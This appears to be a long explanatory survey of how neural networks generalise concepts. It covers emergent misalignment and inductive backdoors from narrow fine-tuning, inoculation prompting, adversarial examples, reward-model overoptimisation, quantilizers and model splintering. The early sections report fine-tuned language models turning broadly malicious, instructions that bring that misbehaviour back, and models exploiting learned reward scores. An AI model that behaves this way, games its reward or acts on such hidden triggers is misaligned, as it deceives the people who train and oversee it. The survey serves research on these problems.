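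Harmless data can have a similar effect. In "Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors" (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use old-fashioned names for bird species. In conversations about other subjects, the model then tended to behave as if it were the nineteenth century, and described the telegraph as a recent invention. The training examples fit both "use old names for birds" and "answer as someone from that period would".

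Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated why models learn the broad rule. Zhang and colleagues report that the team found general misalignment much easier to reach than misalignment confined to the training topic, by measures of efficiency and stability. Efficiency means roughly how well a change of a given size to the network fits the examples, and stability means how well the fit survives small disturbances. A model that has read about many characters who behave badly in general may need only a small adjustment to act like one, while restricting the behaviour to code takes an extra distinction that the examples do not require.

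Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying how quickly a model learned at different stages of fine-tuning on risky financial advice. None of the resulting models both fitted the training data at least as well and behaved meaningfully better on other topics. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues' result, although Zhang and colleagues tried only a few training schedules on one data set.

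Another of their experiments fits the idea of a bad character less well. They fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, but so did the most upvoted answers to the same questions, to a lesser degree, even though good chemistry answers give little evidence of a bad character. Part of the effect may occur because further training of any kind makes a model lose some of its earlier safety training, a possibility Zhang and colleagues also raise.

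Other replications also give reasons for caution. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that narrow fine-tuning did produce misalignment, but that the effect depended heavily on minor features of the data. Answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. When the researchers evened out the lengths, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that measured misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and reports that why narrow fine-tuning generalises so broadly is still contested.

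### Why one rule wins

Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a rival goal when that goal depends on simpler features than the intended goal or provides more frequent feedback. Word matching is simple in this sense because it only requires comparing two lists of words. Keys provide frequent feedback because the agent picks one up before each chest it opens.

How simple a concept is for a network depends on what the network can already compute, much as "green" is simple only for someone who starts with that word. This may be why a nineteenth-century voice can be simpler for a language model than a list of exceptions for birds. Zhang and colleagues found some direct evidence that earlier training matters. Using only a model's internal activity as it read each test question before narrow fine-tuning, they could predict 20–50% of the variation between questions in the model's scores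 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data mattered too, since different narrow data sets produced different patterns of misalignment in the same model.

Some features are also easier to detect in the input than others. The agent that chose a yellow gem over a red line had seen colour and shape together in every training maze, but colour can be detected from a single pixel, while shape requires comparing several. This difference is a plausible explanation for the agent's choice, but it is untested because the experiment used only one pair of objects. In an experiment on restaurant reviews, described below, researchers made an irrelevant feature easier to detect by adding a tag to each review that mentioned it.

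The random seed matters most when these other influences favour the competing concepts about equally. McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT's training had many solutions that were about equally attractive, so small chance differences determined which one each run reached. The design of a network can also determine how much the seed matters. They cite a 2018 experiment in which researchers trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on deliberately ambiguous sentences. For some types, nearly all the copies learned the same rule. For others, some copies strongly favoured one rule and some the other.

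D'Amour and colleagues found that chance can also affect what a model learns before fine-tuning. In the pronoun experiment, five versions of BERT that were pretrained identically except for the random seed differed systematically in how much they relied on gender stereotypes. An engineer who downloads only one pretrained model gets the effects of its seed without seeing how models trained with other seeds behave.

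### Changing what the same examples teach

Researchers can also influence which rule a model learns by changing the instructions that accompany the examples, without changing the answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short maths questions whose correct answers were all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without any special instruction, the model learned to write in Spanish and in capitals, and did both in ordinary conversation too.

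The researchers then added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for the test. The new model answered in English, often in capitals. When they instead added an instruction about capitals, the model learned to answer in Spanish without capitals.

Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising. A model that follows instructions would answer in Spanish anyway, so training has less error to correct by creating a lasting Spanish habit. With the instruction, "speak Spanish when told to" fits the examples as well as "speak Spanish" does, and learning it requires little change to the model. No such instruction explains the capitals, so the model still has to learn them.

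The same effect appears when models are trained on insecure code. Betley and colleagues found that this training caused less misalignment when the conversations presented the code as teaching material. Tan and colleagues later put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example. The model still learned to write insecure code, but it was much less malicious when they tested it without the instruction. The same sentence worked on two other data sets, including one of unusual but harmless tastes in art and music. A longer instruction telling the model that its code often contained a subtle error also worked on the insecure code, but a very similar instruction that didn't mention the error did not.

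In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on more familiar shortcuts. In one experiment, a model learned to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. The researchers selected the training reviews so that those mentioning the restaurant's ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4 and the rest had 0, 1 or 2. The model could learn either to judge how pleased the customer was or to look for a mention of ambiance. The researchers then reversed the pattern in the test reviews. Telling the model during training to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern.

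In another of their experiments, a user's proposed solutions to maths problems were always correct, so the model could learn to agree only with correct solutions or to agree with everyone. Telling it during training to behave as if the solution was correct reduced its agreement with wrong solutions later. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. In four of five cases, the researchers could partly predict which instructions would work by measuring how strongly each produced the unwanted behaviour before training, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The prediction failed for a base model that did not yet follow instructions.

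An inoculated model learns to misbehave when an instruction calls for it, but the training examples do not determine which other instructions the model will treat the same way. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could bring back misalignment in a model they had inoculated against the effects of insecure code. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculation reduced misaligned answers from 11% to 2% on tests with no special instruction, but the rate rose to 13% under some instructions. With a different inoculation, even a request to act as a helpful, honest and harmless model increased misalignment.

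*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that an instruction brings back more of the unwanted behaviour when it produces internal activity more similar to that produced by the inoculation, and that this similarity predicts the effect better than similarity of wording does. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models inoculated with an invented word. Instructions that negated the original one, or replaced the invented word with English synonyms, often still triggered misbehaviour, though the strength varied widely with the seed. Many of the models treated "you are not in this environment" as falling inside the boundary, which a developer might not have expected.

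### Tests with an agreed answer

These experiments support the part of Yudkowsky's argument that concerns examples. Success on held-out cases did not show which rule a network had learned, and the networks often learned one that their makers did not intend. The experiments do not test his further claim that the right boundary depends on human values, because English speakers agree on what the sentence about the doctor and the lawyer means, and a learner can understand it without sharing human values.

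The maze with the yellow line comes closest to testing that claim. Neither colour nor shape is the correct way to generalize from a yellow line. Langosco and colleagues count choosing the gem as an error only if the designer wanted lines, so the answer depends on what somebody wants, as it did for Yudkowsky's paperclip owner. But the designer can state this preference in a few words, without having to weigh one value against another. Emergent misalignment does involve values, though nearly everyone would reject the worst answers, so it does not test hard cases like Schiavo's either.

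The researchers also usually knew the rival rule in advance, an advantage Yudkowsky's programmers lack. They swapped subjects with objects because they suspected word matching, and moved the coin because they had put it in the same place every time. Training several copies of a network can reveal some ambiguities that nobody has thought of. D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 copies disagreed on about 25% of ordinary photographs and 51% of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings, so an engineer could have noticed a problem without knowing any of the rules. But comparing copies doesn't reveal mistakes they all share. Nearly all of McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT gave the same wrong answers about passive sentences.

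## Adversarial examples and the search for extreme cases

Networks make mistakes on inputs that look different from their training cases, such as a coin in an unusual place or a sentence with its subject and object swapped. They also make mistakes on inputs that look just like ones they get right. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies it.

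Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. They found a barely visible change that worked for every image and every network they tried. In one set of randomly chosen photographs, such changes made a leading classifier label all of them as ostriches.

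Random noise that made handwritten digits almost unreadable to people still left about half of them correctly classified, while changes chosen to cause errors reduced accuracy to zero at about a sixteenth of the size. Images altered to cause errors in one network sometimes caused errors in others too, even in networks trained on a separate set of examples. Among six digit classifiers, the error rate these images caused in a second network ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair.

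### How small changes add up

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that starts with a very simple classifier. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "smile" if the total is above zero. Suppose there are n pixels, the weights have an average size of m (ignoring plus and minus signs), and an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. All these changes push the score the same way, so it falls by

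εmn.

For example, a 100 × 100 pixel image has n = 10,000. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the average weight is 0.1, and the attacker changes each pixel by 0.01, then the score falls by 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10. A photograph that scored 4 now scores −6. If the score represents log odds, the classifier's probability of "smile" drops from 98% to about 0.2%, although no pixel has changed by more than 1% of its range.

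Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out. If all the weights are the same size, random changes typically move the score by εm√n, which is only 0.1 here. The effect also depends on the number of pixels, so even the directed attack would move the score by just 0.1 in an image 10 pixels on a side.

To attack a network, Goodfellow and colleagues calculated how its error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then changed every pixel's brightness by a fixed amount, ε, in the direction that increased the error. On handwritten digits, with changes of up to a quarter of the brightness range, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. People could still read the digits easily. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that such classifiers had not learned the concepts behind the labels, and compared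 them to a "Potemkin village", a false front, because they worked well only on naturally occurring images.

The arithmetic is exact for the simple classifier, but it may not explain what happens in a network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves like a weighted sum near a given image. It reports that networks depart from this behaviour more in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. The attack works anyway, so linearity can't be the whole explanation.

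### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any number that one can compute from an image x, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

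E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

The feature is also robust if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

The feature "has a tail" is probably robust, because nobody can remove a tail by changing each pixel slightly. Other useful features are not robust, because they depend on faint patterns that a small change can reverse. Training for accuracy alone rewards a model for using both kinds.

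To test this, the researchers made a training set from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For example, they might slightly alter a picture of a dog so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and then label it "cat". To a person, the picture still showed a dog and the label was wrong. They trained new networks on only these altered pictures and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

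| How the researchers chose the false label | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|
| No false labels (normal training) | 95.3% |
| At random | 63.3% |
| By a fixed rule for each class | 43.7% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy. The last result is the most surprising, because under a fixed rule every dog might be labelled "cat". A network that learned to recognise dogs by what people see would then call ordinary dogs cats. The network must have learned a good deal from the faint patterns, which also occur in ordinary photographs.

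*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this result but found that some adversarial examples work differently. The researchers applied small rotations, crops and colour changes to altered images. After a standard attack, the images kept their false label about 95% of the time. But when the alterations were designed to fool one network and not other copies of it, about 86% of the images went back to their original label. These alterations seem to exploit blind spots in one particular network. Weak attacks relied on such blind spots more often than stronger ones, which mostly used predictive patterns.

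*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the predictive patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes averaging the alterations that several networks produced for the same image. This cancelled out much of the noise and, in one case, revealed a frog-like shape. A network may therefore use some of the same evidence as people but give far too much weight to the faintest parts of that evidence.

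The faint patterns help predict the label, so training favours the unwanted rule that uses them, as it did with the ink marks in the skin cancer photographs.

### How robust networks have become

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which engineers alter images during training and teach the network to give them their original labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut their digit classifier's error rate under their own attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Researchers have since developed stronger attacks. The standard CIFAR-10 test tries four attack methods on every image, and each method may change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

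*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks that had undergone such training with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 75.28% of images under attack and 93.6% of unaltered images, while the best ordinary network correctly classified 99.5% of unaltered images. On ImageNet, a larger collection of more detailed photographs, the 30 robust networks averaged 46.69% accuracy under an attack half as strong. The robust networks' lower accuracy on unaltered images is consistent with their giving up some predictive patterns, though differences in design account for part of the loss.

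People score higher than networks on the altered images, but not perfectly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) built a network that scored 74% under attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and estimated from a small study that people would score about 90%. They attribute the remaining 10% to alterations that change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports a similar preliminary finding for another such collection. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that reaching human performance only by scaling up current methods would take about 10^30 calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips.

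The gap also appears when the changes are visible. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested models on photographs overlaid with geometric patterns. At one level of opacity, even the best models failed to identify about 13% of the images that people identified correctly.

Standard tests only cover images very close to an existing photograph. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested images further from existing photographs, using a program that generates images resembling photographs. They searched its output for images on which two robust classifiers disagreed, for example one favouring "lion" and the other "race car", and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85–87% of the time. The four classifiers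 matched people's choices 48.6–51.3% of the time.

Those last figures are less dramatic than they look, because their average has to be 50%. Whichever label a person chooses, exactly one of the two classifiers agrees. None of the four classifiers was clearly closer to people's judgments than the others. For a fairer comparison, Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust classifiers that had played no part in making the images. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Classifiers that were more robust on the standard test were not detectably closer to people's judgments.

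### What nearby errors imply for the smiley

Yudkowsky's argument required only that a learned concept and a human one differ on some unfamiliar object. Adversarial examples show that they can differ even on images almost identical to ordinary photographs, in networks that do very well on held-out tests. This strongly supports his claim that good performance does not show where a learned boundary lies.

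People with very different values agree that a slightly altered picture of a dog still shows a dog, so adversarial examples are not evidence that the right boundary depends on values. Adversarial training depends on this agreement, which lets engineers label any number of altered images automatically by copying the original's label.

Engineers can't label the molecular smiley that way, since it is not a slightly altered version of anything they have labelled. Whether it counts as a smile depends on the purpose, as it did for the Mona Lisa. A classifier could pass every standard robustness test and still misclassify it, because those tests cover only small changes to existing images.

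### Picking the highest score

Rare errors matter much more when a machine uses a learned score to choose what to do. Suppose a million plans have true values between 0 and 10, and a learned score matches the true value of every plan except one, a worthless plan that scores 100. The average error is 0.0001 points. Someone who picks a plan at random has a one in a million chance of getting that plan, but a machine that picks the highest-scoring plan gets it every time.

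If the score had instead rated one good plan far too low, the machine would have chosen another good one. Maximising therefore selects for plans that the score rates too high, even when no attacker is involved. The risk grows as the search widens. If one plan in a million has this fault, a machine that considers 1,000 random plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding one, while a machine that considers five million has a chance of more than 99%.

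Something similar happens with image classifiers. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes earlier work on "fooling images", in which an evolutionary search produced pictures that people could not recognise but a network classified with high confidence. Reznik and colleagues point out that such classifiers learn to tell one kind of object from another, not objects from meaningless patterns. This helps explain the failure, but a machine that maximised the classifier's output would still end up with meaningless patterns.

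### The faciest possible thing

The same issue arose in the 2022 debate over whether human values might be as learnable as human faces. Nate Soares, of Yudkowsky's institute, objected to Katja Grace's comparison of the two. He suggested asking systems that had learned faces for "the faciest possible thing", and expected the result to look nothing like a human face.

One commenter thought the request for the most face-like picture was confused. An image generator turns random numbers into pictures, and the natural way to get its most face-like picture is to set those numbers to their most probable values, which are zero. The commenter did this with a well-known face generator and got a normal face. One could instead search for the image that a face classifier scores highest, but nobody generates faces that way.

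Another participant replied that an agent with a goal does have to work that way. Someone who wants to write an excellent essay needs to know what makes essays good, and finding the most probable essay doesn't help. For a language model, the most probable text may be a single word repeated. Pursuing a goal requires a score that stays accurate on whatever the search finds, which is much harder to learn than the model of common faces needed to generate a typical face.

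A third participant thought this contrast was too sharp because modern image generators can combine the two. The generator keeps a picture realistic while a classifier steers it towards the request. A machine could perhaps plan the same way, choosing among realistic futures using a learned judgement of which are good. The defender of Soares's point agreed that this keeps faces normal, but said it does so only because faces are common in the training pictures. He predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would produce poor or nightmarish faces if a face classifier steered it.

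Grace and Soares were both right about the systems they had in mind. Grace's example shows that a system can learn what matters about a complicated concept, since it can generate convincing faces even if it has no score that still picks out faces when maximised. Whether Soares's objection applies to a future AI depends on how hard it searches for high scores and how far the search can move from familiar cases. Reznik and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that limiting a search to realistic images is enough to prevent errors, since their search stayed within the generator's output and still found images on which classifiers and people disagreed. However, they searched for disagreement between two classifiers, and a search for one classifier's highest score might have found images that people would classify the same way.

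### When training pushes a score too far

Language models provide a more direct test. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when answers are optimised too strongly for the reward model's score. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and then optimised answers for the smaller models' scores.

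The simplest method they used was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. As n grew, that score kept rising, while the stand-in's score rose at first and then began to fall. They measured how far the selected answers had moved from the language model's usual ones by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for this method is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With d = √KL, the stand-in's score closely followed the curve

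R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. To illustrate with made-up values, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the stand-in's score peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Beyond that, more searching makes the answers worse. Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, generally allowed more improvement before the decline.

The stand-in for human judgement was itself a trained network, so the experiment measured how one learned score diverges from another. Human judgement could diverge from a learned score sooner or in different ways.

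Rafael Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that methods which skip the separate reward model and train directly on people's comparisons show the same decline, sometimes before the model has gone through the data once. Thomas Coste and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models and optimised the lowest of their scores, which nearly eliminated the decline when they selected the best of n answers. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) also found that using several reward models helped, but some exploitation remained because the models shared errors. Reward models that differed in their pretraining seed worked better together than those that differed only in fine-tuning, which fits D'Amour and colleagues' finding that pretraining seeds affect what a model later learns.

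### Staying near known cases

If a learned score is reliable only near familiar cases, a machine could limit how far it moves from them. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, proposed a precise way to do this in "Quantilizers" (2016). A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take in its position. It ranks the actions by the learned score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

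In the example with a million plans, if every plan is equally likely under the base distribution and q is 0.01, the quantilizer picks from the top 10,000 plans, so its chance of choosing the worthless one is 1 in 10,000. If the true values are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the other plans it might choose are worth about 9.95 on average, close to the maximum of 10.

The general guarantee follows from how the quantilizer picks. Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a. Keeping only the top fraction q and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 can multiply any of them by at most 1/q, so for any cost c(a) that is never negative,

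expected cost under the quantilizer = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a),

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of action a. Nobody has to know what the cost is. If one base action in a million would cause a disaster that the designers never imagined, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. With q = 0.0001, the limit is 1 in 100, and with q = 0.000001 there is no protection at all.

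Developers of language models more often penalise KL divergence from the original model. This keeps answers near familiar ones on average but can still allow a rare action to become much more likely. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-billion action to 1%, while leaving the relative probabilities of everything else unchanged, produces a KL divergence of only about 0.15. A quantilizer with the same divergence could make an action at most about 1.16 times as likely.

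A quantilizer is also very unlikely to choose a brilliant plan that people would think of once in a billion attempts. With q = 0.01, the probability is at most one in ten million. Risks also accumulate over many decisions. If each of 10,000 independent decisions carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. And if a machine quantilizes each step of a ten-step plan separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of steps can become up to ten billion times as likely as it would be if people chose the steps.

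A related idea is to make the concept itself conservative, so that it includes the known examples and as little else as possible. Taylor, Yudkowsky and two colleagues discussed this in "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (2016). In the earlier case with eight kinds of object, two simple concepts fitted the labels, "curved and alive" and "curved, alive and visible". A conservative learner would choose the second, which excludes the curved microbe, because nobody has labelled the microbe a smile.

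This works well when familiar examples are good enough, as with paperclips that only have to hold paper, but less well for "happiness", because the classifier would also reject good kinds of life that no labeller had seen. The defender of Soares's point argued that most good futures look strange by present standards, so a machine that stays close to the familiar could not bring them about. His opponent replied that people imagine and plan unfamiliar futures without much trouble, and that a machine could gradually learn to do this from its own results.

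Adversarial examples also pose a problem for a conservative classifier, which needs to measure how close an input is to known examples. An altered photograph is extremely close to the original when measured by pixels, yet a network may classify the two differently. If engineers instead measure closeness using a network's own features, an attacker or an optimiser can exploit those features too.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, doubted that methods like quantilizers are as conservative as they seem or easy to calibrate. With q set to 0.01, a quantilizer's risk of disaster is at most 1 in 10,000 if the base risk is 1 in a million, but it could be as high as 1 in 10 if the base risk is 1 in 1,000. To choose q sensibly, designers need to know roughly how often ordinary actions would cause disaster in the machine's actual circumstances, and past experience is least useful for estimating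 this when those circumstances are new.

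## Model splintering: when the features behind a concept come apart

In 2020, Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, named the problem that arises when the features defining a machine's goal stop occurring together "model splintering". The concept or reward becomes ambiguous because a new model of the world replaces the one in which someone defined it. Armstrong thought the machine should become more cautious when this happens.

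He later used happiness as an example in *Reward splintering for AI design*. Happy people tend to smile, say that they are happy and have certain chemicals in their brains. They are living creatures with a continuous sense of who they are. As long as these features occur together, nobody has to decide which of them "happiness" depends on. A person with frozen face muscles cannot smile but can certainly be happy. A simple program that prints "I am happy" forever has only one of the features, and whether to count it as happy is a judgement call.

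### Models and refinements

Armstrong wanted a definition of "model" that would cover physical theories as well as learning machines. His definition has three parts:

M = {F, E, Q}.

F is a set of features, the properties the model can describe. E is the set of environments the model covers, each a combination of feature values. Q is a probability distribution that gives the probability of some facts about an environment given others.

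The ideal gas law fits this pattern. F contains pressure, volume, temperature and the amount of gas. E contains only moderate temperatures and pressures, because the law fails outside those ranges. Q links the four features, so any three determine the fourth.

A refinement replaces M with a model M* = {F*, E*, Q*} that covers everything M did and is at least as good by some chosen standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. A map q takes each situation in the relevant part of E*, written E*₀, to the old situation it corresponds to. Several new situations can correspond to one old one. To compare the two models' predictions about sets of old situations E₁ and E₂, one calculates

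Q*₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q*(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂)),

where q⁻¹(E₁) is the set of all new situations that correspond to something in E₁. M* is a refinement if Q*₀ is at least as good as Q.

For example, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 24.9 bar for one mole of any gas in a one-litre container at 300 kelvin. The van der Waals equation accounts for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, which vary from gas to gas, and gives about 24.6 bar for nitrogen and 22.4 bar for carbon dioxide. One situation in the old model thus becomes several in the new one, and q discards which gas is in the container. But "pressure" still means the same thing. A machine rewarded for keeping the pressure below 24 bar would change its predictions about carbon dioxide, but its goal would remain unambiguous, and a pressure gauge would show which model predicts better.

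Some changes in physics make a concept ambiguous. In Newton's mechanics, the mass of a system is the sum of the masses of its parts. In special relativity, a system's rest mass can differ from the sum of its parts' rest masses, so "total rest mass" could mean either quantity. Filan (2022), in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, asked Armstrong whether old concepts usually have several possible successors. Armstrong replied that sometimes there is only one, as with energy before and after relativity, and sometimes there are more. The everyday idea of temperature, for example, led both to a quantity that physicists define by energy and entropy and to the study of how hot or cold people feel.

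### Bleggs, rubes and a blue cube

Suppose a reward R is defined on the old model. A refactoring of R is a reward R* on the new model that gives each new situation the same value as the old situation it corresponds to:

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* in E*₀.

This equation does not constrain the rewards R* assigns in situations that the old model did not cover. The reward splinters if several natural refactorings assign different rewards in those situations.

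Armstrong illustrated this with bleggs and rubes, the blue eggs and red cubes from the earlier discussion of predictive categories. Suppose a machine earns 1 for each rube it produces and nothing for a blegg. Colour and shape always agree in training, but later the machine encounters a few blue cubes:

| Object | Probability in training | Probability later | Reward if colour matters | Reward if shape matters |
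|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 0.50 | 0.495 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue egg | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue cube | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| Red egg | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rewards for colour and shape both fit all the training data, as does any mixture αR_colour + (1 − α)R_shape, which would give a blue cube a reward of 1 − α. In Armstrong's fuller version, rubes are also smooth and dark, while bleggs are furred and glow. He considered a reward that gives 1 for a cube, ½ for smoothness and ½ for darkness, and subtracts 1 for redness. Every ordinary rube still gets 1 and every ordinary blegg 0, even though this reward penalises the rubes' colour. If the machine could detect only that an object was red, it would still infer from Q that the object was probably a smooth, dark cube, and treat it correctly. But a smooth, dark, blue cube would get 2, twice as much as an ordinary rube.

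A disagreement about blue cubes doesn't always affect what the machine should do. Suppose a red cube costs 0.5 to make and a blue one costs 0.2. If colour matters, the best choice is a red cube, with a net value of 0.5. If shape matters, it is a blue cube, with a net value of 0.8. *Reward splintering for AI design* proposes comparing what the machine could gain by pursuing each reward separately with what it could gain by pursuing a weighted mixture. With equal weights, the separate gains average 0.65. Under the mixture, a red cube is worth 0.5 and a blue one 0.3, so the best value is 0.5. The difference of 0.15 measures the conflict. If both cubes cost 0.5, the difference would be zero, because no other choice would beat a red cube under either reward.

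*Reward splintering for AI design* therefore distinguishes the splintering of a feature from the splintering of a reward. Suppose a machine is rewarded when people click a button to say they enjoyed talking to it, and they nearly always smile when they click. The machine can't determine whether the reward was meant to track clicks or smiles, but while the two occur together, increasing one increases the other. The reward splinters when the machine encounters people who smile but leave without clicking, or bored people who click at random. Learning more can also remove an ambiguity. For example, a machine rewarded both for making people happy and for enforcing the law might learn that its programmers approve of both, and use their approval to judge cases where the two conflict.

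Armstrong's definition needs the word "natural" because of the problem Goodman raised with "grue". A reward for every red object except one cube that first appears after training also fits the training data. If such rewards counted, almost any new object would make the machine's goal ambiguous. Armstrong therefore required a natural refactoring to be simple to express in the new model, but allowed small errors. He acknowledged that these terms were loose and suggested measuring the degree of splintering instead of giving a yes-or-no answer.

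He also warned that changing a machine's model in stages can hide an ambiguity. Suppose the machine first describes objects only by colour and extends its reward to the whole factory as "count red objects". If it later adds shape to the model, the colour reward carries over without apparent problem. The ambiguity appears only if the machine compares the new model directly with the training data, in which every red object was also a cube. The same comparison can reveal changes in features that nobody noticed during training. If every training rube contained palladium and later ones often contain vanadium, a machine that learns to detect metals can return to the training data and discover that the metal might have mattered.

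### Honour and other moral concepts

Honour is Armstrong's example of a moral concept that has already splintered. People have used the word for reputation, personal integrity, chastity, precedence over others and readiness to take revenge. These were never perfectly correlated, because cultures disagreed about what honour required. But Armstrong thought most people in a culture built around honour would have been sure it was a single thing. He asked what would have happened if Homer had programmed an ancient Greek machine to increase honour. Homer's examples could be consistent with either a machine that increased revenge or one that increased integrity.

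Armstrong's talk slides in *“Generalised” models* list honour, the protection of women and the importance of happiness under the heading "Morality: past, present, and future". As he had explained in 2020, anyone in middle-class Victorian England before 1870 who knew that a person wore dresses in public could predict that she could not vote and, if married, could not own property. Gender now predicts much less, so an instruction to "protect women" written then would leave many modern cases open. Armstrong expected happiness to splinter too. He asked how Homer could best have extended his own preferences, and ruled out telling him to use modern concepts instead, because those will also splinter.

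### From one imperfect model to the next

Many theories of machine learning describe an ideal learner, such as AIXI, an imaginary agent that considers every program that could be generating its observations and gives more weight to short ones. Researchers usually study how close a real machine's model is to the ideal learner's model at the same time, and how the ideal model changes as data arrive. Armstrong thought they had paid too little attention to how the real machine's model changes from one step to the next.

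One of his reasons was that nobody has an ideal moral theory that a programmer could approximate, though some philosophers hope to discover one and others to construct one. People do have moral rules of thumb and some sense of what counts as improving them. They already revise their moral views in steps, often after a thought experiment separates features that had always occurred together.

A machine may also need to solve only part of the problem. A sorting robot has to handle the odd objects that reach it, but it doesn't need a definition of a blegg that works in every possible universe. If staff remove most of the odd objects first, it has even fewer to handle. An ideal learner such as AIXI can also be too narrow. It considers only computable worlds, so it has no correct hypothesis if physics allows processes that no computer can reproduce.

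Another reason is that AIXI's updates don't show when a goal has become ambiguous. If its observations stopped fitting classical physics and started fitting quantum mechanics, it would shift weight from one set of programs to another, as it does after every observation, even though a goal stated in classical terms had become ambiguous. Armstrong thought a machine should become conservative or ask a person for help at that point. A designer could add a check for conflicting rewards to an ideal learner too, and Armstrong accepted that any change of model can be redescribed afterwards as ideal Bayesian learning. But he thought the hard part was finding the missing feature and deciding what to do with it.

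Moving in small steps is also risky because each step may look reasonable while the series ends somewhere that people at the start would have rejected. Armstrong discussed with Filan the example of the American declaration that "all men are created equal". As originally understood, it conflicts with votes for women, but he saw a fairly straight line from one to the other and regarded the change as a successful extension of a moral idea. Most people now agree, but they judge by today's values. A machine that reached a bad conclusion through plausible steps could likewise rate that conclusion as good by the values it had ended up with.

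### Unstated and unsettled preferences

Armstrong distinguished two reasons why a person's instructions might not cover a new case. The person may have a definite preference but not have stated it. For example, someone who asks a robot to put one Lego block on top of another doesn't want it to just flip the first block upside down, and can say so at once. More feedback settles cases like that. Or the person may have no settled preference. The machine then has to find another way to resolve the ambiguity, because asking more questions won't be enough.

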